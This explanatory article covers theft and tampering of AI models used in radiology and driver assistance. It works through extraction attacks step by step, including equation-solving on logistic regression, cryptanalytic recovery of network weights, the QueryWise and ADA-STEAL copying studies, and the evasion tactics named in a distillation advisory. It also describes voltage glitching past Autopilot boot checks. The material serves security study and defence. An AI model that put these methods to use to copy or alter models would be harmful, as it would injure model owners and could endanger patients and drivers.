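# Model theft and parameter tampering in medical and driving AI

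## What model parameters are and how they can be attacked

Model theft means copying a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model without its owner's permission. Parameter tampering means altering such a model without authorisation after training. Both involve the model's parameters, or weights, a long list of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND on protecting the most advanced models, describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI".

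A model may mark a suspicious shadow on a hospital chest scan or decide how far to turn a car's steering wheel. An attacker who copies its parameters gets the product without paying for the data and computing time used to build it, and can search the copy for weaknesses undisturbed. An attacker can also alter the diagnosis or the steering by changing the parameters.

### A network with nine parameters

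Suppose a very small network takes two measurements of a spot on a scan, its size x₁ and its density x₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes two intermediate values and then a score:

h₁ = max(0, 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.1)

score = 1.2h₁ − 0.7h₂ − 0.3

A positive score sends the patient to a specialist. The architecture consists of two inputs, two intermediate units that cut off at zero, and one output. The parameters are the nine numbers set during training. For a spot with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 0.72, h₂ is 0.10 and the score is 0.494, so the patient goes to the specialist. Changing the 1.2 to 0.4 lowers the score to −0.082, so the patient is sent home, and the software shows no error message. Anyone who copies the architecture and the nine parameters has the whole product.

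Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, which take up a lot of storage. Training software usually keeps each one as a 16-bit or 32-bit number with a fractional part. For the finished product, engineers often quantise the model, which means they store each weight as a small integer and keep one scale factor for a whole group of weights. With a scale of 0.01, the 1.2 above becomes 120 and the −0.7 becomes −70. A weight of 0.8037 becomes 80, and the remainder is lost. An 8-bit integer can hold any whole number from −128 to 127. Storing a billion parameters at 8 bits each takes 1 gigabyte instead of the 4 gigabytes needed at 32 bits, but loses a little precision.

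### From the training server to the graphics chip

The training software writes the weights from the training server's memory to a file. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, lists common file formats, including ONNX, HDF5, PyTorch and TensorFlow, because attackers may search public repositories for them. A model file usually comes with other files. The model page *tensorrt vad*, for a small driving planner that works with the open-source driving software Autoware, offers the network as ONNX files, with a separate file for the architecture, input normalisation and class definitions. Someone who swapped two class names in that separate file would change the meaning of the output without changing any weights.

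The supplier sends these files to the hospital or the car in a software update, and the device writes them to flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. Some devices then compile the model into an "engine", a version for their own graphics chip. According to *tensorrt vad*, an engine works only with the chip architecture and compiler version used to build it, so Autoware builds it on the local machine. The supplier's checksum of the original ONNX file therefore does not cover the engine that the chip runs.

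At start-up the software loads the weights from flash into main memory and then into graphics memory, where the chip reads them again for every image. (Chips whose processor and graphics unit share one memory skip the copy to graphics memory.) A running device may therefore hold several copies of the same weights. If an attacker changes the copy in flash, the change survives a restart, but a change in main or graphics memory lasts only until the device next loads the weights from storage. Even a temporary change may last long enough to endanger a car on a motorway.

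### Three deployments

How much an attacker can do depends mostly on where the model runs. MITRE describes access to a model as a range, from full knowledge of its internals down to access to the physical surroundings where its sensors collect data.

In the first case, a company runs a radiology model on rented cloud computers, and hospitals send it scans over a network. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such services as interfaces that accept inputs and return outputs without revealing the model's architecture or parameters. Anyone with an account, or with somebody else's password, can send inputs. The company's engineers can read the model files, and the cloud provider's administrators may be able to as well, depending on who holds the encryption keys. Data-centre technicians have physical access to the hardware. If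 the company rents a shared machine, the provider's other customers may run code on the same machine. The company sees every query and can limit or refuse suspicious ones.

When the same model runs on a hospital's own server, the supplier loses much of that oversight. Scans arrive from the scanners and the image archive, so radiographers and anyone able to upload a scan from outside can supply inputs. The parameter file is on a disk the hospital controls. Unless the supplier has encrypted the file and kept the decryption key out of reach, the hospital's IT administrators, a support contractor with a remote login, or an intruder with administrator rights can read it. Anyone with a key to the server room can access the hardware. If other clinical programs share the server, a security flaw in any of them could let an attacker run code on the same machine as the model.

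A driver-assistance model inside a car is the most physically exposed. Anyone can influence its camera inputs by painting, sticking or parking something beside the road, although a bystander does not see the model's outputs. The owner can keep the hardware indefinitely, and mechanics, thieves and second-hand buyers have it for a while. Whether they can read the files or run their own code depends on the maker's locks, and some products have hardly any. According to the release notes *openpilot 0.9.9*, owners of the comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, can plug a desktop graphics card into its spare USB-C port. The owner may be an attacker who harms the manufacturer by copying the model, or may be endangered, along with everyone else on the road, by a stranger who tampers with it.

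### Theft, tampering and their neighbours

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can learn something, from integrity, which means that only authorised people can change it. Model theft breaches confidentiality because someone obtains the parameters, or a working reconstruction of what they compute, against the owner's will. Tampering breaches integrity because someone changes the stored parameters without authorisation.

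Theft and tampering can each happen without the other. A thief who copies a model file leaves the original working as before, so the owner may never notice. The chip maker NVIDIA has published the weights of its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal these weights, but a carmaker that builds on them still needs the weights in its cars to match the ones it tested.

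Model theft is easy to confuse with the leaking of training data, which is a different loss of confidentiality. The US standards institute NIST (2025) puts both under "privacy" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but separates attacks on the privacy of the data from attacks on the privacy of the model. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* also distinguishes private information about training data from extraction of the model itself. Membership inference, for instance, is an attack on the data, in which the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, finding that a person's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis, and the attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, even an approximate one.

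The two attacks also need different defences. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model's output can reveal about any one training record, protects against membership inference, but NIST notes that it doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, because it was designed to protect the data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by whether they run from data to model, model to data or model to model. However, they note that a successful extraction can be a first step towards recovering training data.

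Two other kinds of attack are related to tampering. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples, so the developer's own training run produces bad parameters. In an evasion attack, usually called an adversarial example, the attacker changes the input but not the parameters. For example, if somebody edits the scan given to the nine-parameter network so that the size of the spot reads 0.5 instead of 0.9, the score comes out at −0.03 and the patient goes home, even though the network is unaltered.

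Comparing the parameters in the device with the ones the supplier released distinguishes tampering on the device from data poisoning and evasion attacks. The parameters differ after tampering on the device. They match after an evasion attack, and also after data poisoning, because the supplier unknowingly released the damaged version. Detecting tampering in the supplier's own files before release requires comparing the released parameters with those produced by training. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Either poisoning or tampering can introduce one, so finding a backdoor does not show how it got there.

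NIST calls altering a model's parameters "model poisoning" and places it mainly in training and the supply chain. It leaves attacks on the platforms that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. Tampering with a deployed device fits neither category neatly, because the attacker often uses a conventional break-in or a hardware fault, but the resulting damage is a wrong prediction.

### Three hard cases

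A competitor could send thousands of scans to the radiology service, record the answers and train a new model on them, without taking any file from the supplier's server. The copy's parameters will not match the original's, and the answers alone are not enough to recover the original's with certainty. For example, doubling the three numbers in the formula for h₁ above and halving the 1.2 leaves every score the same, so no query can distinguish the two versions. NIST cites a result by Jagielski and colleagues that this sort of attacker cannot extract the exact model and can at best build one that behaves like it. NIST still counts the attempt as a compromise of the model's confidentiality.

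This can be called theft even though the customer paid for each answer, because permission to receive answers does not include permission to reconstruct the model. The supplier tried to prevent reconstruction by keeping the parameters on its own machines. There is still a fair objection to the term, since MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes the access itself as legitimate. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attack in terms of unauthorised access or an attempt to compromise integrity, and a paying customer's queries fit neither part comfortably. The competitor's model is a copy because its training answers came from the target. Similar behaviour alone does not prove copying, since two companies that train honestly on similar scans will get models that mostly agree.

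Unauthorised fine-tuning is harder to classify. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data, which changes its parameters. Suppose a hospital engineer fine-tunes the installed radiology model on local scans without asking the supplier, and its accuracy improves. This fits the NIST glossary's definition of *tampering*, an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. It is not an integrity violation under the 2025 taxonomy, which defines that as forcing a system to perform worse against its objectives. The glossary's wider definition is better for medical and driving systems. Doctors would be relying on parameters the supplier never tested, and an improvement on local scans may hide worse results for a group of patients nobody checked. A developer who fine-tunes a private copy of an openly licensed driving model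 is not tampering if the licence allows it, because the change is authorised.

In the last case, a cosmic ray strikes a memory chip and flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If it flips the leading bit of the stored 120, the number becomes −8 and the example patient goes home. An attacker who flipped the same bit on purpose would leave the same parameters. Under the glossary's definition, only the attacker's change is tampering, because only that change is intentional. Integrity is lost either way, and a check that compares parameters against a reference would flag both changes. The difference matters when estimating risk, because radiation strikes bits at random, while an attacker picks the ones that do the most harm.

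### What each kind of access permits

Researchers call an attack black-box if the attacker sees only outputs, and white-box if the attacker also sees the architecture and parameters. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and uses "grey-box" for everything in between. Under NIST's definitions, someone with a stolen parameter file but none of the training scans is a grey-box attacker. The simpler two-way division is enough for questions about stored parameters.

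Both terms describe what an attacker knows about a model, which is separate from whether the attacker can change it. A hospital employee with read-only access to the model file can steal the model but cannot alter it. Querying a model does not normally change it either. The exceptions are systems that keep learning from user input, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016.

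The table lists what an attacker could do with each form of access if there were no defences. A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a computation, such as power use, from which an attacker can infer what the chip is computing. Rowhammer means repeatedly accessing rows of memory until the disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows.

| Attacker's access | Who might have it | Theft | Tampering | Related attacks |
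|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence the sensor's surroundings, see no outputs | Pedestrian or other driver | None | None | Manipulated inputs |
| Send inputs and read answers (black-box) | Customer of the radiology service; radiographer | Approximate copy through model extraction | None, unless the system learns from its inputs | Inferring training data; manipulated inputs refined by trial |
| Read the stored files (white-box) | Supplier's engineer; hospital administrator; car owner, if the files are unencrypted | Exact copy | None directly, but reveals which parameters matter most | More precise manipulated inputs; stronger inference of training data |
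| Write to the stored files or the update | Supplier's release engineer; hospital administrator; intruder with the same rights | Exact copy, if the attacker can also read | Any change, including a backdoor; survives a restart | Altered class definitions or input scaling |
| Touch the hardware | Data-centre technician; hospital IT staff; car owner or mechanic | Reading storage chips; side channels | Rewriting flash storage; inducing faults | Replacing or disconnecting sensors |
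| Run code beside the model | Another cloud customer; other software on the hospital server or the car's computer | Side channels through shared hardware | Bit flips through Rowhammer, on vulnerable memory | Slowing or crashing the system |

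## Copying a model by querying it

A hospital that subscribes to a radiology service has black-box access to the model, which means it can only send scans and receive answers. An attacker with the same access can copy some small models exactly by treating the answers as equations and solving for the parameters. For the larger models in commercial use, attackers usually collect thousands of answers and train a new model to reproduce them.

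### Solving for the parameters

Florian Tramèr and colleagues described the equation-solving attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Its simplest target is logistic regression, which might turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk of stroke. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

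p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

The attacker can undo the squeezing, because the logarithm of the odds equals the sum itself:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. The unknowns are d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as no equation follows from the others. For example, if the model has two inputs, three query points on a straight line are not enough.

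Suppose a service with two inputs returns 0.2689 at (0, 0), 0.7311 at (1, 0) and 0.3775 at (0, 1). The log-odds are −1, 1 and −0.5. At (0, 0) both weights are multiplied by zero, so the bias is −1. Moving to (1, 0) adds w₁ and raises the log-odds by 2, so w₁ is 2. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) adds w₂ and raises them by 0.5, so w₂ is 0.5, and the attacker has the whole model after three queries.

Rounding the answers gives the owner very little protection. If the service returned only two decimal places, the same calculation would give a bias of −0.99 and weights of 1.99 and 0.51. Returning only "high risk" or "low risk" reveals less, but the attacker can still find where the label changes by repeatedly halving the interval between a "low" and a "high" input. Ten halvings between (0, 0) and (1, 0) place the change at x₁ = 0.5 to within a thousandth, and a similar search along the other axis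 places it at x₂ = 2. Those two points fix the ratios between the bias and the weights but not their overall size, since doubling all three numbers leaves every label the same. The copy will therefore sort patients as the target does, but it cannot reproduce the target's probabilities.

### Why deep networks are harder

The nine-parameter network that scored spots on scans shows what changes when a model has intermediate units. As long as both of its units are above zero, the formula collapses to

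score = 1.31x₁ − 0.15x₂ − 0.61

Three queries reveal these three numbers, but each number combines several parameters, and many different networks would produce the same numbers. To separate the parameters, the attacker has to find the inputs at which a unit switches on or off.

If x₂ stays at 0.2 while x₁ rises from zero, the score first climbs with a slope of 0.35. The slope jumps to 1.31 at x₁ = 0.15 and falls to 0.96 at x₁ = 0.56. The first unit switches on at the first bend, where the slope in the x₁ direction rises by 0.96 and the slope in the x₂ direction by 0.48. These increases have the same two-to-one ratio as the unit's weights, 0.8 and 0.4, and the position of the bend gives the unit's bias on the same scale.

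Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this principle in 2020 on networks the size of those that read handwritten digits, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). The networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which have the same cut-off at zero as the example.

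As in the earlier example of doubling and halving, the scale of each unit stays unknown, but this is harmless, and researchers agree on a standard scale. A bend also shows where a unit switches but not on which side it is active. A unit with weights −0.8 and −0.4 and a bias of 0.2 would be active on the opposite side of the line but cause exactly the same jump in slope. Choosing the wrong side, or "sign", for one unit distorts what the attacker can observe of every later layer, because later layers are visible only through earlier ones.

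Recovering the signs was at first the slow step. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) describe how it became faster in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. In 2024, a new algorithm for attackers who see the model's raw scores made the running time grow as a power of the network's size instead of exponentially. Researchers used faster sign recovery of this kind to extract a network of 1.2 million parameters, although Ito and colleagues date the first complete extraction of trained networks from raw scores to 2026. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extended the attack to units that multiply negative values by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero. The extended attack also worked when the service returned probabilities instead of raw scores, even if it returned only the highest few.

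### Extraction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes but can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. In the nine-parameter network, the boundary is the line where the score is zero, and it bends at about x₁ = 0.48, x₂ = 0.16, where the second unit switches. The attacker can find points on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between two inputs with different labels, then use those points to work out the boundary's direction on either side of a bend. From several bends caused by the same unit, the attacker can work out that unit's weights and bias, again without the sign.

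In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published a way to find the sign. Starting from a bend, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the unit that causes the bend is active. This takes a great many queries. In tests on trained networks, the researchers avoided the problem by reading the boundary's direction from the target's parameters, which a real attacker would not have.

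Ito and colleagues compare angles instead. Only an active unit helps set the direction of the boundary, so the angle between the unit's weights and the boundary varies more from bend to bend on the active side. The calculation uses bends the attacker has already collected and usually needs no more queries. They tested both methods on a digit-reading network with five hidden layers of 128 units, supplying 50 bends per unit and error-free values for everything else. The angle method gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 units in the second to fifth layers, compared with 337 for the older method.

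They then ran the whole attack using only labels, on networks with four or six hidden layers of just 16 units each. The networks were trained to recognise digits or clothing. The attack recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies matched their targets on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random noise, so the figure does not show how well the copies match on actual digits. The attack needed 400,000 bends for each six-layer target, which has about 14,000 parameters if it takes the usual 784 pixels.

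Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and is attacking a fully connected ReLU network that runs at high numerical precision. A radiology model is far from meeting these conditions. A hospital service accepts images with a fixed number of grey levels, so an attacker cannot place a query exactly on a bend. Its model will usually be convolutional or a transformer, and engineers may have quantised it, which makes the slopes harder to measure. Attackers may not always need to know the architecture, since *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) studies the case in which they don't.

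Extraction still works poorly on networks that classify photographs, even when the attacker can see inside the target. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) gave its attack access to the target's gradients, internal values and parameters during the extraction, and then trained the copy on the target's labels. The reconstructions of two networks that classify small photographs agreed with the targets on 56.40% and 58.29% of images. On the largest artificial network, the method found no units in the deepest ReLU layer. It found between 51 and 57 when the units let through a fraction of each negative value instead of outputting zero. A hospital whose model is a logistic regression should assume that a customer can copy it exactly, but none of these results comes close to an exact copy of a full-sized imaging model.

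### The last layer of a language model

In language models, including those that write radiology reports, the last layer is easier to expose than the others. It turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word the model can produce). If a model has 4,000 internal numbers and 100,000 tokens, each full list of scores has 100,000 entries, but every list is a combination of the same 4,000 columns of parameters. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 4,000 full lists can count how many independent directions they contain, which gives the width of the model. The same calculation recovers the last layer, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

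Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied this idea to commercial language models in 2024. Their attack needs the scores, or enough information to reconstruct them, so a service that returns only text gives the attacker much less information. The attack also doesn't recover the model's internal layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* describes an attack on one type of internal block, but only in isolation, outside a complete model. The last layer alone can't generate a report, so someone who wants a working copy has to get it another way.

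### Training a copy on the target's answers

The usual way to copy a model is to have it label a large set of inputs, then train a new model on its answers, as the radiology company's competitor did in the earlier example. The new model can have any architecture because the copier isn't trying to recover the original's parameters. Developers use the same technique, called knowledge distillation, to compress their own large models into small ones. Using the target model to label medical images saves considerable time that specialists would otherwise spend labelling them.

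The quality of a copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. A competitor planning to sell a diagnostic product cares about accuracy, the share of cases the copy gets right. Someone studying the target's weaknesses cares more about agreement, the share of cases in which the copy gives the target's answer, right or wrong. A copy can be accurate without behaving much like the target. For example, if a target gets 110 of 122 images right and a copy gets 94 right, they may agree on as few as 82 images or as many as 106, depending on whether the copy repeats the target's mistakes or makes its own.

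### A gallbladder-cancer model copied with 5,000 queries

Those totals come from an experiment on ultrasound images. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied RadFormer, a model that classifies gallbladder images as normal, benign or malignant. They made at most 5,000 queries and used only the top label in each answer. They used none of RadFormer's training images. Instead, they drew their queries from 15,800 frames of 64 public ultrasound videos and ignored the videos' diagnoses.

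Their method, QueryWise, also uses the frames they never sent. They first train an "anchor" model on the target's 5,000 outputs, holding back a tenth to choose the training settings. The anchor then estimates probabilities for the remaining 10,800 frames, and the final copy trains on both sets. For the frames the target has labelled, the target's outputs carry a weight of 0.6 and the anchor's probabilities 0.4. For the others, the anchor's probabilities and those of a "teacher" carry equal weight. The teacher is a running average of the copy's own parameters, which keeps a single bad batch of images from disrupting the training. Frames on which the anchor is less than 95% confident don't count towards the training.

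The researchers tried several architectures. The table shows scores for their most accurate copy, based on an image transformer called DeiT, and for the anchor it started from. It also shows scores for the copy with the highest agreement, based on an older convolutional design called ResNet50, and for two radiologists from an earlier study. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy over three classes | Agreement with target | Malignant images recognised (sensitivity) | Other images recognised as not malignant (specificity) |
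|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90.16 | – | 92.86 | 90.00 |
| DeiT copy, queried frames only | 71.31 | 74.59 | 78.57 | 81.25 |
| DeiT copy, QueryWise | 77.05 | 77.05 | 90.00 | 76.00 |
| ResNet50 copy, QueryWise | 72.95 | 80.33 | 81.00 | 79.00 |
| Radiologist A | 70.0 | – | 70.7 | 87.3 |
| Radiologist B | 68.3 | – | 73.2 | 81.1 |

These percentages come from a small test set of 122 images, which Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) assembled and describe in *Surpassing the Human Accuracy*. The set has 31 normal, 49 benign and 42 malignant images. The target classified 110 of the 122 correctly (90.16%), and the best copy classified 94 correctly (77.05%). QueryWise improved the DeiT copy by 7 images over its anchor, and a copy using the Inception-v3 architecture by only one.

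If accuracy and agreement were measured on the same 122 images, the percentages imply that the DeiT copy repeated at most 6 of the target's 12 mistakes. The ResNet50 copy got fewer diagnoses right, 89 against 94, but it agreed with the target on 98 images, which is possible only if it repeated 9 or 10 of the 12 mistakes. An attacker looking for cases in which the target fails would learn more from the ResNet50 copy, even though it is less accurate.

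Raj and colleagues claim that their copy outperforms radiologists, with 77% accuracy against 70%. The comparison is correct, but the 70% is for sorting images into three classes. A doctor's most urgent question is whether the image shows cancer. On that question, Basu and colleagues report 81.6% accuracy for Radiologist A and 78.4% for the other radiologist. The copy's accuracy on the same question, calculated from its sensitivity and specificity, is about 81%, which is no better than Radiologist A's. The copy missed about 4 of 42 malignant images but raised a false alarm on about 19 of the other 80. Radiologist A missed nearly three in ten malignant images but raised a false alarm on only one in eight of the rest.

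The sample is also too small for a gap of seven percentage points to mean much. A 95% confidence interval around the copy's accuracy runs from about 69% to 84%. Even that range is optimistic, because the full collection contains 1,255 images from 218 patients, nearly six per patient, so the 122 test images may come from only about twenty people. The radiologists' percentages fit a total of 120 images better than 122, which suggests that they did not read exactly the same set the copy was tested on. They also saw still images with no other information about the patient, whereas a radiologist in a clinic can move the probe and read the notes. The 77% is the best test-set score among eleven copies, six of which scored above 70%. The experiment shows that an attacker can get a useful classifier with 5,000 queries and no expert labelling, but it is weak evidence that the classifier is better than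 a doctor.

Real attackers may not have such suitable images. Several of the researchers who collected the target's training images also produced the public videos, so the two sets may resemble each other more than scans from an unrelated source would. On a second task, recognising COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia in lung ultrasound, the copies did much worse. The target was 89.91% accurate, while the QueryWise copy was 63.87% accurate and agreed with the target on 71.22% of images. The QueryWise copy recognised only 33.12% of the COVID-19 images, against the target's 83.43%. A plain copy trained on randomly chosen queries was slightly more accurate overall, at 65.97%.

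### Three attempts to spoil the answers

A service can try to make its answers less useful for training a copy. Raj and colleagues tested three defences that alter the probabilities the target returns. Maximum Angular Deviation (MAD) and Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) do this to push the copy's training in a wrong direction. Adaptive Misinformation (AM) gives misleading answers to inputs that look different from the ones the target normally receives. They tested the defences against three older attacks, not against QueryWise, and used a simplified version of RadFormer because the defences rely on gradients that the full model cannot supply. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

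| | No defence | MAD | AM | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.34 | 80.32 | 88.52 | 86.88 |
| Copy from randomly chosen queries | 75.40 | 78.68 | 62.29 | 69.67 |
| Copy from the queries it was least sure about | 74.59 | 64.75 | 65.57 | 75.40 |
| Copy from queries chosen for variety | 70.49 | 72.13 | 72.95 | 79.50 |

In five of the nine pairings, the copy was more accurate with the defence than without it. Four of those gains were 4 images or fewer and may be chance, but the copy from varied queries gained 11 under GRAD². Adaptive Misinformation did best. With it, the copy from random queries got 16 fewer images right and the copy from least-sure queries got 11 fewer, while the target lost only one. However, it did nothing to stop the attacker who chose varied queries. Under MAD, the target lost 11 correct diagnoses out of 122, which few hospitals would accept. A defence that changes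 the probabilities but not the top answer has no effect on an attacker who receives only the top answer. Owners can also monitor queries, or mark a model so they can recognise a copy later.

### A report-writing model copied with photographs

Every answer from an image classifier is useful for training a copy, because the classifier has only a few labels to choose from. A report-writing model picks from thousands of words, and the attacker needs answers that contain the medical ones. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied CheXagent, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, without any medical images. They queried it with small photographs of everyday things such as mushrooms.

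An earlier attack called Knockoff Nets had already copied a classifier for diabetic eye disease using ordinary photographs. With CheXagent, ordinary photographs led to simple, repetitive reports that seldom mentioned a disease. The new method, ADA-STEAL, adds two steps to get more varied ones:

1. The attacker sends 500 photographs to the target and trains a general-purpose image-and-text model on the reports that come back.
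2. Zephyr-7B, a freely available language model, writes varied descriptions of healthy and diseased chests without seeing any image.
3. For each photograph, the attacker calculates a pattern of noise that should make the current copy produce one of these descriptions. Noise that works on the copy often has a similar effect on the target.
4. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the target and trains the copy on the reports it returns, then repeats the process until the budget of 1,500 queries runs out.

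In one example, a photograph of a mushroom with added noise led CheXagent to report an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The report is nonsense as a diagnosis, but the copy can still learn from it how CheXagent describes an abnormal chest. The copy never trains on Zephyr's descriptions, so mistakes in them do limited harm.

Shen and colleagues tested the copies on 3,858 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection and 590 from the IU X-Ray collection. They compared each generated report with the reference report for that X-ray using three metrics. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two reports share in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words. RadGraph extracts the clinical findings and their relations from each report and measures how many match, so it is the most relevant of the three for a doctor. Each table cell gives the ROUGE-L,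 BERTScore and RadGraph scores in that order.

| | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Target (CheXagent) | 26.5 / 53.0 / 20.7 | 32.2 / 58.7 / 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before copying | 14.6 / 8.0 / 0.7 | 14.1 / 11.2 / 0.3 |
| IDEFICS with Knockoff Nets | 20.2 / 45.3 / 12.5 | 22.9 / 48.1 / 14.0 |
| IDEFICS with ADA-STEAL | 23.2 / 49.0 / 15.6 | 29.8 / 52.9 / 19.4 |
| Reset CheXagent with ADA-STEAL | 24.7 / 44.5 / 18.7 | 26.6 / 52.5 / 25.8 |

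IDEFICS, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, started with almost no clinical content and reached about three quarters of the target's RadGraph score. The other starting model did better, reaching 99% of the target's score on IU X-Ray. But that model is CheXagent itself with its language part reset to a general-purpose version, so it apparently kept an image part trained for X-rays. IDEFICS is the fairer test because an attacker who does not know what the target is would not start with that advantage.

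None of the three measures shows how closely the copy agrees with the target, because they all compare the copy's reports with the reference reports, not with the target's. A copy that scores nearly as well as the target may still make different mistakes. The target's RadGraph score is only 26.1 out of 100 on the easier collection, so matching it is a modest achievement. In a further test with another target, Med-Flamingo, the copy looked better than its target on ROUGE-L, scoring 17.2 against 12.8, but its RadGraph score was less than half the target's, at 1.2 against 2.7.

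The choice of images affected the score. In a comparison that used weaker noise, everyday photographs gave IDEFICS a RadGraph score of 14.1 on MIMIC-CXR, and replacing a tenth of them with real X-rays raised it to 15.5. Using only real X-rays lowered it to 7.9. The researchers attribute this drop to the added noise, which distorts X-rays that were already the right kind of image. Images of random pixels gave a score of zero.

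The experiments used a single fixed instruction and assumed that the target model always gives the same report for the same image. The researchers judged the reports with automatic measures and GPT-4. They did not test any defences, and they point out that existing ones suit classifiers better than models that generate text. Adding noise to a radiology report as a defence could also mislead the doctor who reads it.

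### Copying language models on a large scale

By 2026 the US government was treating this kind of copying as an industrial-scale problem. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained that foreign companies were releasing models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on what they call "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say the Chinese government probably knew.

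The agencies say the companies try to avoid notice. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams of developers, and spread requests over the model makers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, switching automatically when one route gets blocked. They also use unofficial intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get round the bans on use from China. They design some requests to draw out the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than a bare answer. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

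Either the advisory's dates or its list of copied models must be imprecise. It says that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but also that R1 came out in early 2025, before that period ended. The twelve also include GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's signs of such a campaign, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share such information and subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. Help Net Security adds that a provider may pass suspects to a less capable model without telling them. A chatbot company can risk occasionally doing this to an innocent customer, but a radiology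 service that did the same might give a patient the wrong diagnosis.

The advisory is evidence that companies think the method is worth paying for, but the capabilities it describes, which range from coding and mathematics to legal work and customer service, do not include diagnosis or driving. It measures the campaigns in tokens and requests, which do not show how closely the resulting models match their targets. A company that trains on the answers of twelve different models isn't copying any one of them in the way the ultrasound experiment copied its target.

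The attack on the gallbladder model needed only 5,000 queries, which a clinic sending 200 scans a day would reach in 25 days of ordinary use. Alarms set to trigger at millions of requests would miss it. A driver-assistance model that runs inside a car may receive no queries over a network. If the maker's locks allow it, the owner can play recorded video into the device and store the outputs, and the maker has no account to watch or suspend. Such a model returns a steering angle or a path, which gives an attacker more information than a label would, but its output may depend on earlier frames and the car's speed as well as the current image. A copy that matches it on single images could still produce different outputs on the road.

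## Taking a model directly from hardware or company files

Anyone who can read the complete model from a car's computer, a hospital's server or the supplier's files gets an exact copy without querying it. However, the maker may have encrypted the file or locked the device, and many published attacks on hardware obtain only the architecture or a small share of the weights.

### Getting past the start-up checks in Tesla's Autopilot

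Many devices check every time they start that the maker has signed their software. A program stored permanently in the chip verifies the digital signature of the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. An attacker with physical access to the circuit board can sometimes get past these checks by voltage glitching, which means briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage so that the chip makes an error and accepts software it should have rejected.

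Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) have used glitching on chips from several generations of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance computer. In 2021 they targeted the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip found in older Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes a hidden start-up program that the manufacturer uses for testing and disables in the chips it ships. A glitch turned the program back on and gave the researchers the highest level of control over the chip. They extracted firmware and the keys that decrypt later stages of the start-up, but do not report taking any neural networks.

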